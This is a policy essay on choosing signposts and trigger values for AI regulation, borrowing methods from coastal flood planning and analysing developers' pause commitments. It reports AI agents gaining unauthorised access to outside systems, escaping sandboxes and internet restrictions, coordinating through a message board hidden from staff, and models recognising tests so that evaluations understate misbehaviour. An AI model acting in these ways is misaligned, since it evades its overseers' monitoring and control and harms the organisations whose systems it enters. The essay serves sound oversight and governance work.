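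Perplexity has fallen sharply again since GPT-5.3, so pretraining is contributing more than it did. This conclusion is tentative because OpenAI's test set is small, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text. Critics also suspected that testing on code exaggerates recent progress, because developers now train more on it. Ivanov's results suggest this matters little, since he got much the same answer with code, web pages and other texts.

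Officials could therefore track the share of capability gains that perplexity doesn't explain, which was about half in Ivanov's open-weight systems. If that share rose quickly, they would know that rules based on training runs were covering less and less of the danger.

A similar calculation separates progress due to larger training runs from progress due to better methods. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes combining index scores with estimates of training compute to measure how much the compute needed to reach a given score falls over time. The compute estimates are rough because many developers don't disclose how much they use.

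The first sign of a new paradigm might be a failed forecast. Kaplan says researchers can use loss to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could ask developers to file such a prediction before each large training run and report the result afterwards. Several results well above the predictions would suggest a new method, and several well below would suggest that progress had stalled. A developer could game this by filing vague predictions, so the regulator would have to ask for a number and a range.

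But a regulator would receive no predictions from a developer too small to file them, and a breakthrough that needs little computing is most likely to surprise people by coming from such a developer. The best available sign is probably a published model that scores far above others that used similar amounts of computing. Anyone can download the model by then, so this signpost comes late in the scenario where it matters most.

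### Distribution

Existing estimates of the lag between the best closed and open-weight models range from about three months on general benchmarks to seven months for hacking. The lag may be growing. Open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year in Ivanov's figures, compared with Epoch's figure of 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. If both trends continued, open models would fall behind by another 3.3 points each year, or about two and a half months of frontier progress.

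The lag between frontier and open models is easy to understand, which makes it convincing, but analysts can calculate it only after an open model has caught up. Until then, they know that the lag is at least as long as the time that has passed. Developers can also make their models look closer to the frontier by training them for well-known benchmarks. And a model can be six months behind in general ability but much less far behind in biology. Governments should therefore run their own unpublished tests for the dangers they care about.

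The concentration of computing power would show whether one company is pulling ahead. Anthropic describes computing power as among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). However, its proposed measure shows how one company divides its computing power between uses, and a government also needs to compare companies.

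Competition authorities' standard measure of concentration can be applied to computing by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. If five developers have 20 percent each, the total is 0.20. If one has 60 percent and four have 10 percent each, it is 0.40. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated, 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The main difficulty is deciding whose computing it is, because cloud companies own many chips that AI developers use.

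### Reports of harm

Capability measures can't show whether AI is hurting anyone, so a government also needs to count incidents. Politicians find these counts more convincing than any index, but the counts depend heavily on how hard people look for incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The official count rose by a third because the search improved, with no change in how the models behaved.

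California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, the Rupture Brief reports. That number depends on what counts as losing control, so a regulator should fix a definition in advance. It should also publish how many transcripts or systems people searched alongside the number of incidents they found, since they may find fewer incidents only because they searched less.

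Because incident counts come late, they work best for harms that start small and grow, such as fraud.

### How AI indicators have failed

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic found when it tested its models for biological weapons risk. When it announced the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models now pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, because a model that answers correctly may still be unable to help an amateur succeed in a laboratory.

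Anthropic therefore supported a large trial in a real laboratory, which was more realistic than the early but unreliable quick tests. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. The company added protections as a precaution, but says its uncertainty weakened its case when it wanted others to act. It has since reworded the threshold.

Even clear tests stop being useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Errors in the questions make it impossible to score much above 93 percent honestly, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. The faster models improve, the sooner this happens. Suppose a test can distinguish between models over a sixteenfold range of ability,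 which is four doublings. It stays useful for 56 months if ability doubles every 14 months, but for only 12 months if ability doubles every three. At the faster rate, a government that takes a year to design and approve such a test would be approving one that is already out of date.

Test results can also understate misbehaviour when models recognise that they are being tested. In a test by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have been sure, and its suspicion may not have changed its behaviour. But suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.2 percent of runs. In ordinary use the rate could be up to 25 times as high.

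Improvement is then hard to interpret. Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after its hacking exercise affected real people. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. A government that relaxed its rules because of the better results would be right if training explained them, but badly wrong if test awareness did.

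Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its analysis. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) raises wider doubts. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, but they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the report, so closer access might have eased their doubts or deepened them.

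Their doubt is serious even though they agreed with the conclusion. Suppose an assessment comes out as "low risk" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low, and 80 percent of the time when it is high. Someone who starts at even odds and then reads "low risk" should be only 53 percent confident that the risk is low. Before relying on such an assessment, a government should find out how it performs on a model known to be dangerous. Developers can test this by training a model to secretly misbehave and asking a separate team to assess it.

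### A dashboard for a national government

The table is a starting point for a government that has a technical institute similar to UK AISI. Every signpost has an owner that must collect and report the figures. Each owner is a public body because developers, although they supply much of the data, have too much to lose from a bad reading.

| Signpost | Source | Frequency | Owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
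| Points gained on Epoch's index in the past year | Epoch AI | Quarterly | Technical institute | Equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Developers' records, checked by evaluators on site | Quarterly | Technical institute | Developers control the evidence |
| Perplexity on a shared, secret set of texts | Outside tests of newly pretrained models | After every large training run | Technical institute | Misses gains from later training |
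| Share of capability gains that perplexity doesn't explain | Calculated from the index and the perplexity tests | Twice a year | Technical institute | Needs many models, so it changes slowly |
| Open-weight lag in biology and hacking | Unpublished tests of downloadable models | At every major release | Health and cyber security agencies | Known only once an open model catches up |
| Concentration of computing | Chip sales and cloud companies' records | Twice a year | Competition authority | Owners and users of chips differ |
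| Serious incidents, with the amount searched | Mandatory reports and audits of transcripts | Monthly | AI regulator | Late, and sensitive to definitions |
| How often models suspect a test | Safety tests before and after release | For every new frontier model | Technical institute | Models may not write down their suspicions |

Officials should read these signposts together. Suppose the index gains 12 points in six months instead of the usual eight. If research speed and perplexity have barely changed, one company may have found a better way to train models after pretraining, and the regulator should check whether its rules still cover the most dangerous models. If research speed has jumped as well, a fast takeoff is more likely, and the government should speed up work on the measures it holds in reserve. In either case, good results on safety tests would give little reassurance if the newest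 models also treat prompts as possible tests more often.

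## Setting the values that trigger a change of course

Once a government has chosen its signposts, it has to decide which reading of each one should trigger which action. If the trigger value is too low, the government pays for protections before anyone needs them, and if it is too high, the protections come too late. Flood planners have worked on this problem for years, and studies from New Zealand and the Netherlands have quantified it.

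### From signal to trigger to threshold

Planners usually set three values. The threshold is the reading at which the current measure reaches its tipping point. The trigger is an earlier reading, at which officials start to put the next measure in place. The signal comes earlier still, and at that reading they begin to plan and consult so that they are ready for the trigger.

Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, worked out all three for coastal flooding at six places in New Zealand. As a signpost, they counted smaller storm tides, which are high tides that a storm has raised further. These become more common as the sea rises, so counting them can give early warning of larger ones. Average sea level was a poor signpost because El Niño and similar cycles push it up and down within a decade, and extreme floods are too rare and random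 to reveal a trend.

| Stage | Storm tide to count | Average number in ten years at present sea level | Number in ten years that marks the stage | Median start of that ten-year period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A height with an 18% chance each year | 1.8 | 5 | 2030 |
| Trigger | A height with a 5% chance each year | 0.5 | 5 | 2043 |
| Threshold | A height with a 1% chance each year | 0.1 | 5 | 2054 |

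The threshold here is only an illustration, and a real council would agree on one with its residents.

Waiting for five storm tides protects a council from overreacting to one bad winter. If the sea stopped rising, and each year counted at most once, the chance of five such tides in a given decade would be about 2 percent for signal-sized tides and less than 1 in 10,000 for trigger-sized ones.

This reliability takes time to achieve. The years in the table mark the start of each ten-year period, so a council that waits for the fifth trigger-sized tide might not be sure until about 2053, just before the threshold's decade begins. Even if the council could be sure in 2043, it would have only 11 years. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a decade may be too short for a change as large as moving a community. They suggest using a smaller, more frequent storm tide as the trigger.

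But an earlier trigger is more likely to be premature. Stephens and colleagues were 80 percent confident that their signal would come before the threshold, but only 50 percent confident that their trigger would. They found it hard to choose a value that would reliably be reached before the threshold without sometimes being reached decades too soon. They recommend adding other kinds of trigger, such as insurers withdrawing cover.

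The New Zealand values also didn't work everywhere. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, where storms add little to the tides, the signal was already occurring and the three stages came close together. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where storm surges are much larger, the stages came later and overlapped more. Stephens and colleagues had to design new values for all four places. AI regulators who copy a trigger from hacking to biology should expect the same difficulty, because the time between a model first giving useful help and becoming seriously dangerous may be quite different.

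### Working back from the threshold

If a signpost rises at a steady rate, the trigger follows from simple arithmetic:

trigger = threshold − rate of change × lead time

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a government believes that its present safeguards will stop being adequate at a score of 200, and that new ones take nine months to prepare. Models gain 10.5 points in nine months, so the trigger is 189.5. If progress doubles in speed, the government needs a margin of 21 points and the trigger falls to 179. (At 16.6 points a year, another estimate for the same index, the margin is about 12.5 points.)

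A change of that size has happened before. Epoch's trend for models that don't reason in steps was 6 points a year. A planner who used that rate would have set the trigger 4.5 points below the threshold. At 14 points a year, models cover that distance in less than four months.

Planners also need time to notice that the rate has changed. According to the University of Southampton's *Earliest detection of sea level rise accelerations to inform planning and implementation*, a research project on the Thames, detecting an acceleration in sea level rise could take from years to more than a decade. Building defences is also slow. Planning for the Thames Barrier started soon after the 1953 flood, and the Barrier began operating in 1982.

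AI progresses faster than the sea rises, but the problem is the same. Epoch AI's trend line reached 168.0 on 12 November 2026, and its 90 percent prediction interval for the next leading model ran from 164.5 to 174.1. If progress had doubled in speed that day, the best score would have taken about five months to exceed that range. By then it would have risen by 12 points, more than the 10.5-point margin. A government therefore can't count on moving its trigger after it notices an acceleration, so it has to choose a margin large enough for the faster rate.

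Scores also rise in steps, because developers release models one at a time. The largest recorded step since September 2024 was 6 points, from OpenAI's o1-mini to o1. If the best model scores 189.4, just under the trigger, and the next one gains 6 points, the government has about four months left instead of nine. Lowering the trigger by 6 points, to 183.5, would protect against a jump of this size, but the government would start about five months early if no such jump occurred.

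Measurement error may justify a further buffer. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the margin of about 3 points either way equals nearly three months of progress. But officials who add up a worst case for every possible error will set a trigger so low that it has already been met. They should add the margins that matter most and check the total against several of the futures they are considering.

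Lead time is longer than it looks because it starts when the signpost reaches the trigger, before anybody gives the order. For flood defences, Lawrence and colleagues include public consultation, design, costing, funding, permits, buying land and construction. In AI, a regulator first has to get the result. METR's review of Anthropic's July risk assessment came out 16 weeks after the date it covered. Adding four months for a similar delay raises the lead time from nine months to 13, and the margin from 10.5 points to about 15.

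Some measures take so long that the right time to start them has already passed. The first EU standard for high-risk AI systems appeared 41 months after the Commission requested it. If scores rise 14 points a year, a measure that slow needs a margin of 48 points, so a threshold of 200 would require a trigger of 152. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score in November 2025. A government in this position can only begin at once and look for something quicker to use in the meantime. Each month it cuts from the lead time raises the trigger by a little over a point and makes a premature start less likely.

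When a quantity grows by doubling, the planner sets the trigger by dividing the dangerous level by 2^(L/D) rather than subtracting from it. Here L is the lead time for preparation and D is the doubling time. With a lead time of nine months, the trigger is 64 percent of the dangerous level if ability doubles every 14 months, and 12.5 percent if it doubles every three months.

All of these calculations assume that somebody knows where the threshold is. AI regulators mostly can't calculate it the way dike engineers can from the height of a wall, and a general index gives them limited help. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for an employee. So a high score doesn't show that a model can replace a researcher, and it shows even less about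 whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The index is better suited to an early signal that starts only planning. A trigger for costly action should use a test that measures the danger more directly.

### False alarms and misses at the Afsluitdijk

Even a well-chosen trigger will sometimes be wrong, because signposts are noisy. It may fire when no change is needed (a false alarm) or fail to fire when one is (a miss). Dutch researchers calculated the chances of both for the Afsluitdijk, the dam between the IJsselmeer and the Wadden Sea.

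The national standard for the dam is protection at a level of 1 in 10,000 years. In the plan the researchers examined, engineers renovate the dam and decide in about 2050 whether to alter it again. If the risk of failure has risen to 1 in 5,000 years, they make the dam higher. If the risk has fallen to 1 in 12,000 years, they remove part of the dam's outer core and use the space for nature and recreation. The risk depends on how quickly the sea rises and how strong storm surges become.

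The researchers simulated a signpost's readings under present conditions and under conditions that would require a higher dam. They then tried many trigger values. For each value, the chance of a false alarm is the share of present-day readings above it, and the chance of a miss is the share of readings from the higher-dam conditions below it. Raising the trigger reduces false alarms but increases misses. A trigger value can keep both errors rare only if the two sets of readings overlap little.

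The first signpost was the average rate of sea level rise over ten years. It detected dangerous acceleration in that rise with very little error, but it was useless for detecting stronger storms, because storms can get worse while the average sea level rises as expected. A planner who was sure that only sea level would change could have relied on it, but would have been poorly protected if that assumption was wrong.

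The highest water level of each year, averaged over a long period, worked for both dangers. The combined expected cost of false alarms and misses was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres. But the same signpost could not reliably show that the risk had fallen to 1 in 12,000, because the readings would look too much like today's. Adding four neighbouring gauges helped, although an appreciable chance of error remained. The researchers treated the five gauges as independent, but one storm can raise the water at all of them, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

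Their method also shows when monitoring isn't worth relying on. A trigger set so low that it always fires is equivalent to a fixed policy of raising the dam, and one set so high that it never fires is equivalent to a fixed policy of leaving the dam alone. An adaptive plan is better only if some trigger value in between has a lower expected cost than both. If no such value exists, the planners need either a better signpost or a fixed policy that is robust without one.

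Choosing a signpost is mainly technical, but the researchers regard setting its trigger value as partly political, because false alarms and misses hurt different people. This is also true in AI, where most false alarms hurt developers and their customers, while a miss could harm anyone.

### The same calculation for an AI test

Suppose a regulator tests whether models can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The numbers that follow are invented. Scores for models at today's level average 0 and vary with a standard deviation of 1, because of differences in prompting, grading and whether the model suspects a test. Scores for models at the danger point have the same spread and average d. With the trigger at t, the chances of error are:

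false alarm = 1 − Φ(t)

miss = Φ(t − d)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If d is 3, the test separates safe and dangerous models fairly well, and a trigger halfway between them, at 1.5, gives about a 7 percent chance of each error. If d is only 1, the halfway trigger is at 0.5 and the chance of each error is about 31 percent.

Halfway is the right place only if both errors are equally bad. Suppose a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, and the regulator gives equal weight to the possibility that models are still at today's level and the possibility that they have reached the danger point. The best trigger is where a small move in either direction would add as much cost from one error as it saves from the other:

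best trigger = d/2 − ln(R)/d

If R is 20, ln(R) is about 3, so the best trigger is 0.5 for the strong test and about −2.5 for the weak one. The table measures harm in units of one false alarm.

| Policy | False alarm | Miss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test (d = 3), trigger at 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 0.70 |
| Strong test, trigger at 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.22 |
| Weak test (d = 1), trigger at 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 3.24 |
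| Weak test, trigger at −2.5 | 99% | 0.02% | 0.50 |
| No test, adopt the safeguard now | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

The strong test cuts the expected cost by more than half compared with adopting the safeguard now, even though the regulator has to accept a false alarm almost a third of the time. At its best trigger, the weak test almost always fires and saves less than 0.2 percent of the cost of adopting the safeguard now, which is probably less than the test would cost to run. If the test is weak and the danger is serious, the regulator should therefore adopt the safeguard now.

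Mistaking a weak test for a strong one is much worse than the reverse. A regulator who believes d is 3 will set the trigger at 0.5. If d is really 1, the chance of a miss is 31 percent instead of 0.6 percent, and the expected loss is 3.24 instead of 0.22. A regulator who wrongly believes the test is weak will adopt a safeguard too early, with a loss of about 0.50. Since nobody has measured d for most AI dangers, it makes sense to assume a low value until experiments with models known to be dangerous support a higher one.

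### What happens if the weights change

Equal weight is an assumption, and people who disagree about the pace of AI won't all accept it. If p is the weight on the danger point, the formula becomes:

best trigger = d/2 − ln(R × p/(1 − p))/d

The table keeps R at 20 and varies p.

| Weight on danger | Strong test: best trigger | False alarm / miss | Weak test: best trigger | False alarm / miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
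| 50% | 0.5 | 31% / 0.6% | −2.5 | 99% / 0.02% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 11% / 4% | −0.3 | 62% / 10% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2% / 17% | 2.1 | 2% / 86% |

The strong test has some influence on the decision whatever weight someone gives the danger. With the weak test, someone who gives the danger a weight of 50 percent adopts the safeguard almost regardless of the score, and someone who gives it 1 percent hardly ever does, even when the danger is real, so both do roughly what they would have done without the test. The weak test is most useful at weights in between. At 10 percent, it lowers the expected cost by about 17 percent compared with adopting the safeguard now, the fixed policy with the lower expected cost of the two.

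Better tests also reduce political disagreement. Suppose a developer thinks a miss is no worse than a false alarm, while a health ministry thinks it is 20 times worse. With equal weights, their preferred triggers are 1 point apart on the strong test and 3 points apart on the weak one. Improving the test may therefore do more to settle the argument than negotiating further over the trigger.

A committee that can't agree on p or R can instead set a maximum chance of a miss, which requires no odds. This is a fixed minimum standard, like the one that suits irreversible harms. If the committee allows a 1 percent chance of a miss, the trigger is d − 2.33, which is about 0.7 for the strong test and about −1.3 for the weak one. The chance of a false alarm is then 25 percent with the strong test and 91 percent with the weak one. The committee can then decide whether to tolerate that many false alarms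 or adopt the safeguard at once.

The committee also has to say how often it will run the test. If each test has a 7 percent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 24 percent with four tests and 56 percent with monthly tests.

### Using several signposts together

Lawrence and colleagues advise councils to decide in advance whether to act on one signpost or only when several agree. This choice makes a large difference. Suppose a regulator has two strong tests with independent errors, and each test has a trigger of 1.5.

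| Rule | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use one test | 7% | 7% |
| Act if either score is above 1.5 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Act only if both scores are above 1.5 | 0.4% | 13% |
| Act if the average score is above 1.5 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Averaging gives the best balance when both tests measure the same danger, but it is a poor choice when they measure different ones. At the Afsluitdijk, for example, a reassuring reading for sea level could cancel out an alarming one for storms. Likewise, a regulator should not average a biology score with a hacking score, because either danger alone is enough to justify action.

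The other two rules suit different kinds of action. A regulator might order further tests or start drafting a restriction if either score is high, since those steps cost little and are easy to reverse. It might require both scores to be high before it stops a training run. But a 13 percent chance of missing a catastrophic danger is high, so the easily reversed steps have to include enough protection to contain a dangerous model while officials check the result.

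Averaging can also make up for weak tests, at least in theory. Nine independent tests with a d of 1 are as good as one test with a d of 3. In practice their errors are seldom independent, because a model that recognises one biology test will probably recognise others. If the errors of every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.5, the combined d cannot exceed about 1.4 however many tests are averaged, and with a halfway trigger each error rate stays at 24 percent or more. A different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory trial or an inspection of the model's internal activity, would add more than another set of questions.

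A signpost can have a good overall record and still be a bad trigger. Lawrence and colleagues simulated river floods at 43,862 locations in New Zealand under 24 combinations of climate models and emissions. The threshold was a 50 percent increase in the average size of each year's largest flood, and the best signal was a 40 percent increase in the same average. The signal had a good record mainly because it did not fire at places where the river never reached the threshold. When it fired, false alarms outnumbered useful warnings in most regions. Where rivers crossed the threshold, most did so in the same period as the signal, which would have left no time to prepare.

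An AI test could earn a similar record by correctly passing hundreds of harmless models. Regulators should ask how often it detects dangerous ones and how far in advance, and they should count a warning that comes too late to act on as a miss.

### Triggers for relaxing a measure

Safeguards need criteria for ending as well as for starting, partly because being able to end a safeguard makes it reasonable to start it earlier. Suppose an unnecessary safeguard would last two years without a review, but only three months with one. If its cost is proportional to how long it lasts, a false alarm costs an eighth as much with a review, so R rises from 20 to 160. The best trigger for the strong test then falls from 0.5 to about −0.2.

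Deciding when to relax a safeguard is hard. At the Afsluitdijk, the researchers found it much easier to detect that the dam had become too weak than that it had become stronger than necessary. In AI, the signpost's value may never fall, because a model that can help make a weapon this year can still do so next year. A regulator therefore needs other grounds for relaxing a safeguard. A long laboratory trial might show that the original alarm was false. Vaccines, software repairs or better monitoring might raise the threshold, so that a capability that once justified the safeguard no longer does. Each of these grounds needs its own signpost and trigger value, chosen in advance.

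If someone publicly releases an equally capable model, restricting access may become pointless. But the danger is then greater than before, so the regulator should replace the restriction instead of simply lifting it.

The value for relaxing should be well below the value for tightening. Otherwise, a model whose true level is close to the trigger would keep crossing it by chance, and the regulator would repeatedly impose and lift the same protections. In the invented example, the regulator might tighten after one score above 1.5 but relax only if four later scores average less than 0.5. A model at today's level has an 84 percent chance of meeting this condition for relaxing. A dangerous model has less than one chance in a million of meeting it with the strong test, but a 16 percent chance with the weak test. Sixteen percent is far too high, so a regulator who adopted a safeguard because the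 test was weak can't use that test to remove it.

A slowdown in AI progress is also difficult to confirm. If the rise in Epoch AI's best score slowed from 14 points a year to 6, the score would take about five months to drop below the prediction interval starting from the trend line, and more than a year starting from the top of the interval. Officials would then have to rule out an international agreement as the cause. A trigger for relaxing a rule therefore needs a second condition, such as evidence that developers free to train larger models have tried and gained little.

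Officials should publish the value for relaxing a safeguard at the same time as the value for imposing it. Once the safeguard is in place, developers have a reason to make it easier to relax, and people who fear the technology have a reason to make it harder.

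## Getting developers and governments to act when a trigger is reached

The three Hawke's Bay councils agreed on what residents would find intolerable, but balked at paying the first large bill. A trigger for AI can fail in the same way, because the developer would have to spend money or accept a delay just when a valuable model is nearly ready. Anthropic and OpenAI reached their own triggers in 2025 and 2026, and their responses are the best evidence so far of whether companies will act.

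### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

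In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly guard against chemical and biological weapons, although ambiguous test results left it unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers, and that it could put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost without other developers doing the same.

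The next level would have been much harder. On 24 February 2026, before reaching it, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It said that the ambiguity of its thresholds had weakened the case for action by others, and that the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. It also said that the highest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone and might be impossible without collective action. RAND had found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its competitors continued, less responsible developers might take the lead.

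Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because under the old policy doing so could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of explicitly nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report explaining its decisions to proceed.

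The trigger for automated AI research also changed. Previously, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Now the trigger is a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and making such a case is only a recommendation for the industry.

Critics complained that Anthropic had presented the promise as more binding than it was. The company had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it didn't correct the many people who believed this. Its defenders can point out that an escape clause made the promise conditional from the start, and that version 3.0 did not weaken any existing safeguard.

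Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, which they consider the best of the three. They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent.

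Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to pause, which was more honest than waiting for a dangerous model and then finding an excuse. But such a promise matters only when pausing would be expensive, and Anthropic dropped its promise largely because of that expense.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

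Around the same time, OpenAI acted on one of its pre-set thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. A model can reach that level in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

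OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also described a new monitoring system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If an alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish that it is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

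The 30-minute rule is a good trigger because staff don't have to prove that anything is wrong before they stop. But an agent that can hack well-protected systems could do a lot of damage while they decide. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that by November it also had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but somebody has to give that order first.

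The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In one test, it had broken out of a browser and run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI now considered its safeguards good enough to release the model, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, OpenAI began a second pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent in a training run that got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. But OpenAI made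 that disclosure on 25 September, five days into the pause, so it can explain only when the pause was announced.

| Action | What prompted it | Whether the response was ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | A pre-set threshold that models might have crossed | Mostly |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | No |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra work, 7 August 2026 | A pre-set threshold that Astra might have crossed | Partly; OpenAI worked out many of the details afterwards |
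| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | An agent's escape from internet restrictions | No |

OpenAI's accounts of the first pause differ slightly. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited Astra's abilities. In September it wrote that it had paused for two weeks after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The incident was probably the main cause, though the Astra finding gave the company another reason to keep the largest run on hold.

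In these four cases, the pre-set thresholds led to safeguards and partial restrictions, while both broader training pauses followed incidents. The thresholds still had some use, since both companies acted when they only suspected a crossing, which is the right response if a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. But neither company had written down in advance that an escape like the one in September would stop all its most advanced training.

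An incident can also be a pre-set trigger, so developers could commit now to how they would respond to one. For example, a developer could commit to halting all tool-using runs of a model if any of its agents reaches an outside system without permission. Staff could recognise that event far more easily than they can judge whether a model is "Critical". The developer should also specify what would end the halt. In September, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left outsiders no way to check whether it had restarted too soon. It also said it expected to pause again, so it has good reason to agree on the terms before the next incident.

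### Why a commitment must be revisable but hard to revise

Nobody can rely on a commitment that a developer can rewrite whenever it likes, but a developer that can never rewrite its commitment may eventually have to follow a rule that no longer makes sense. For example, a test may stop measuring the danger, or AI progress may speed up so much that the old trigger leaves too little time to act.

Few people would suspect the Thames planners of moving a date to make money when they review their plan every ten years, but a developer profits from moving its own triggers. The developer also knows more than anyone else about its models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed a threshold because it learned something about the danger or because the safeguards turned out to be expensive. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason in February 2026.

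Timing can make the suspicion worse. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, the same month that Astra reached one of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI had good reason to rewrite it, because most of the document dated from 2023, when the dangers it covered were mostly theoretical. But it is hard to trust a company to revise a rule fairly while that rule is delaying one of its own products.

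A fixed amendment procedure would help. METR found that company frameworks commonly include a process for updates, and that process could make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. A developer could tighten a rule immediately, but would have to give 90 days' public notice before loosening one, and could apply the looser rule only to models it had not yet begun to train. It would also have to publish the new evidence behind the change, so that the public could see if that evidence concerned only cost or competition.

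Such a procedure would have allowed Anthropic to make its February changes, but only after three months in which critics could object. The developer would still have an incentive to avoid declaring that a model has reached a threshold, and that incentive might grow because the developer could no longer escape a burdensome rule quickly. Someone other than the developer therefore has to help judge the evidence.

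### Who decides whether a trigger has been reached

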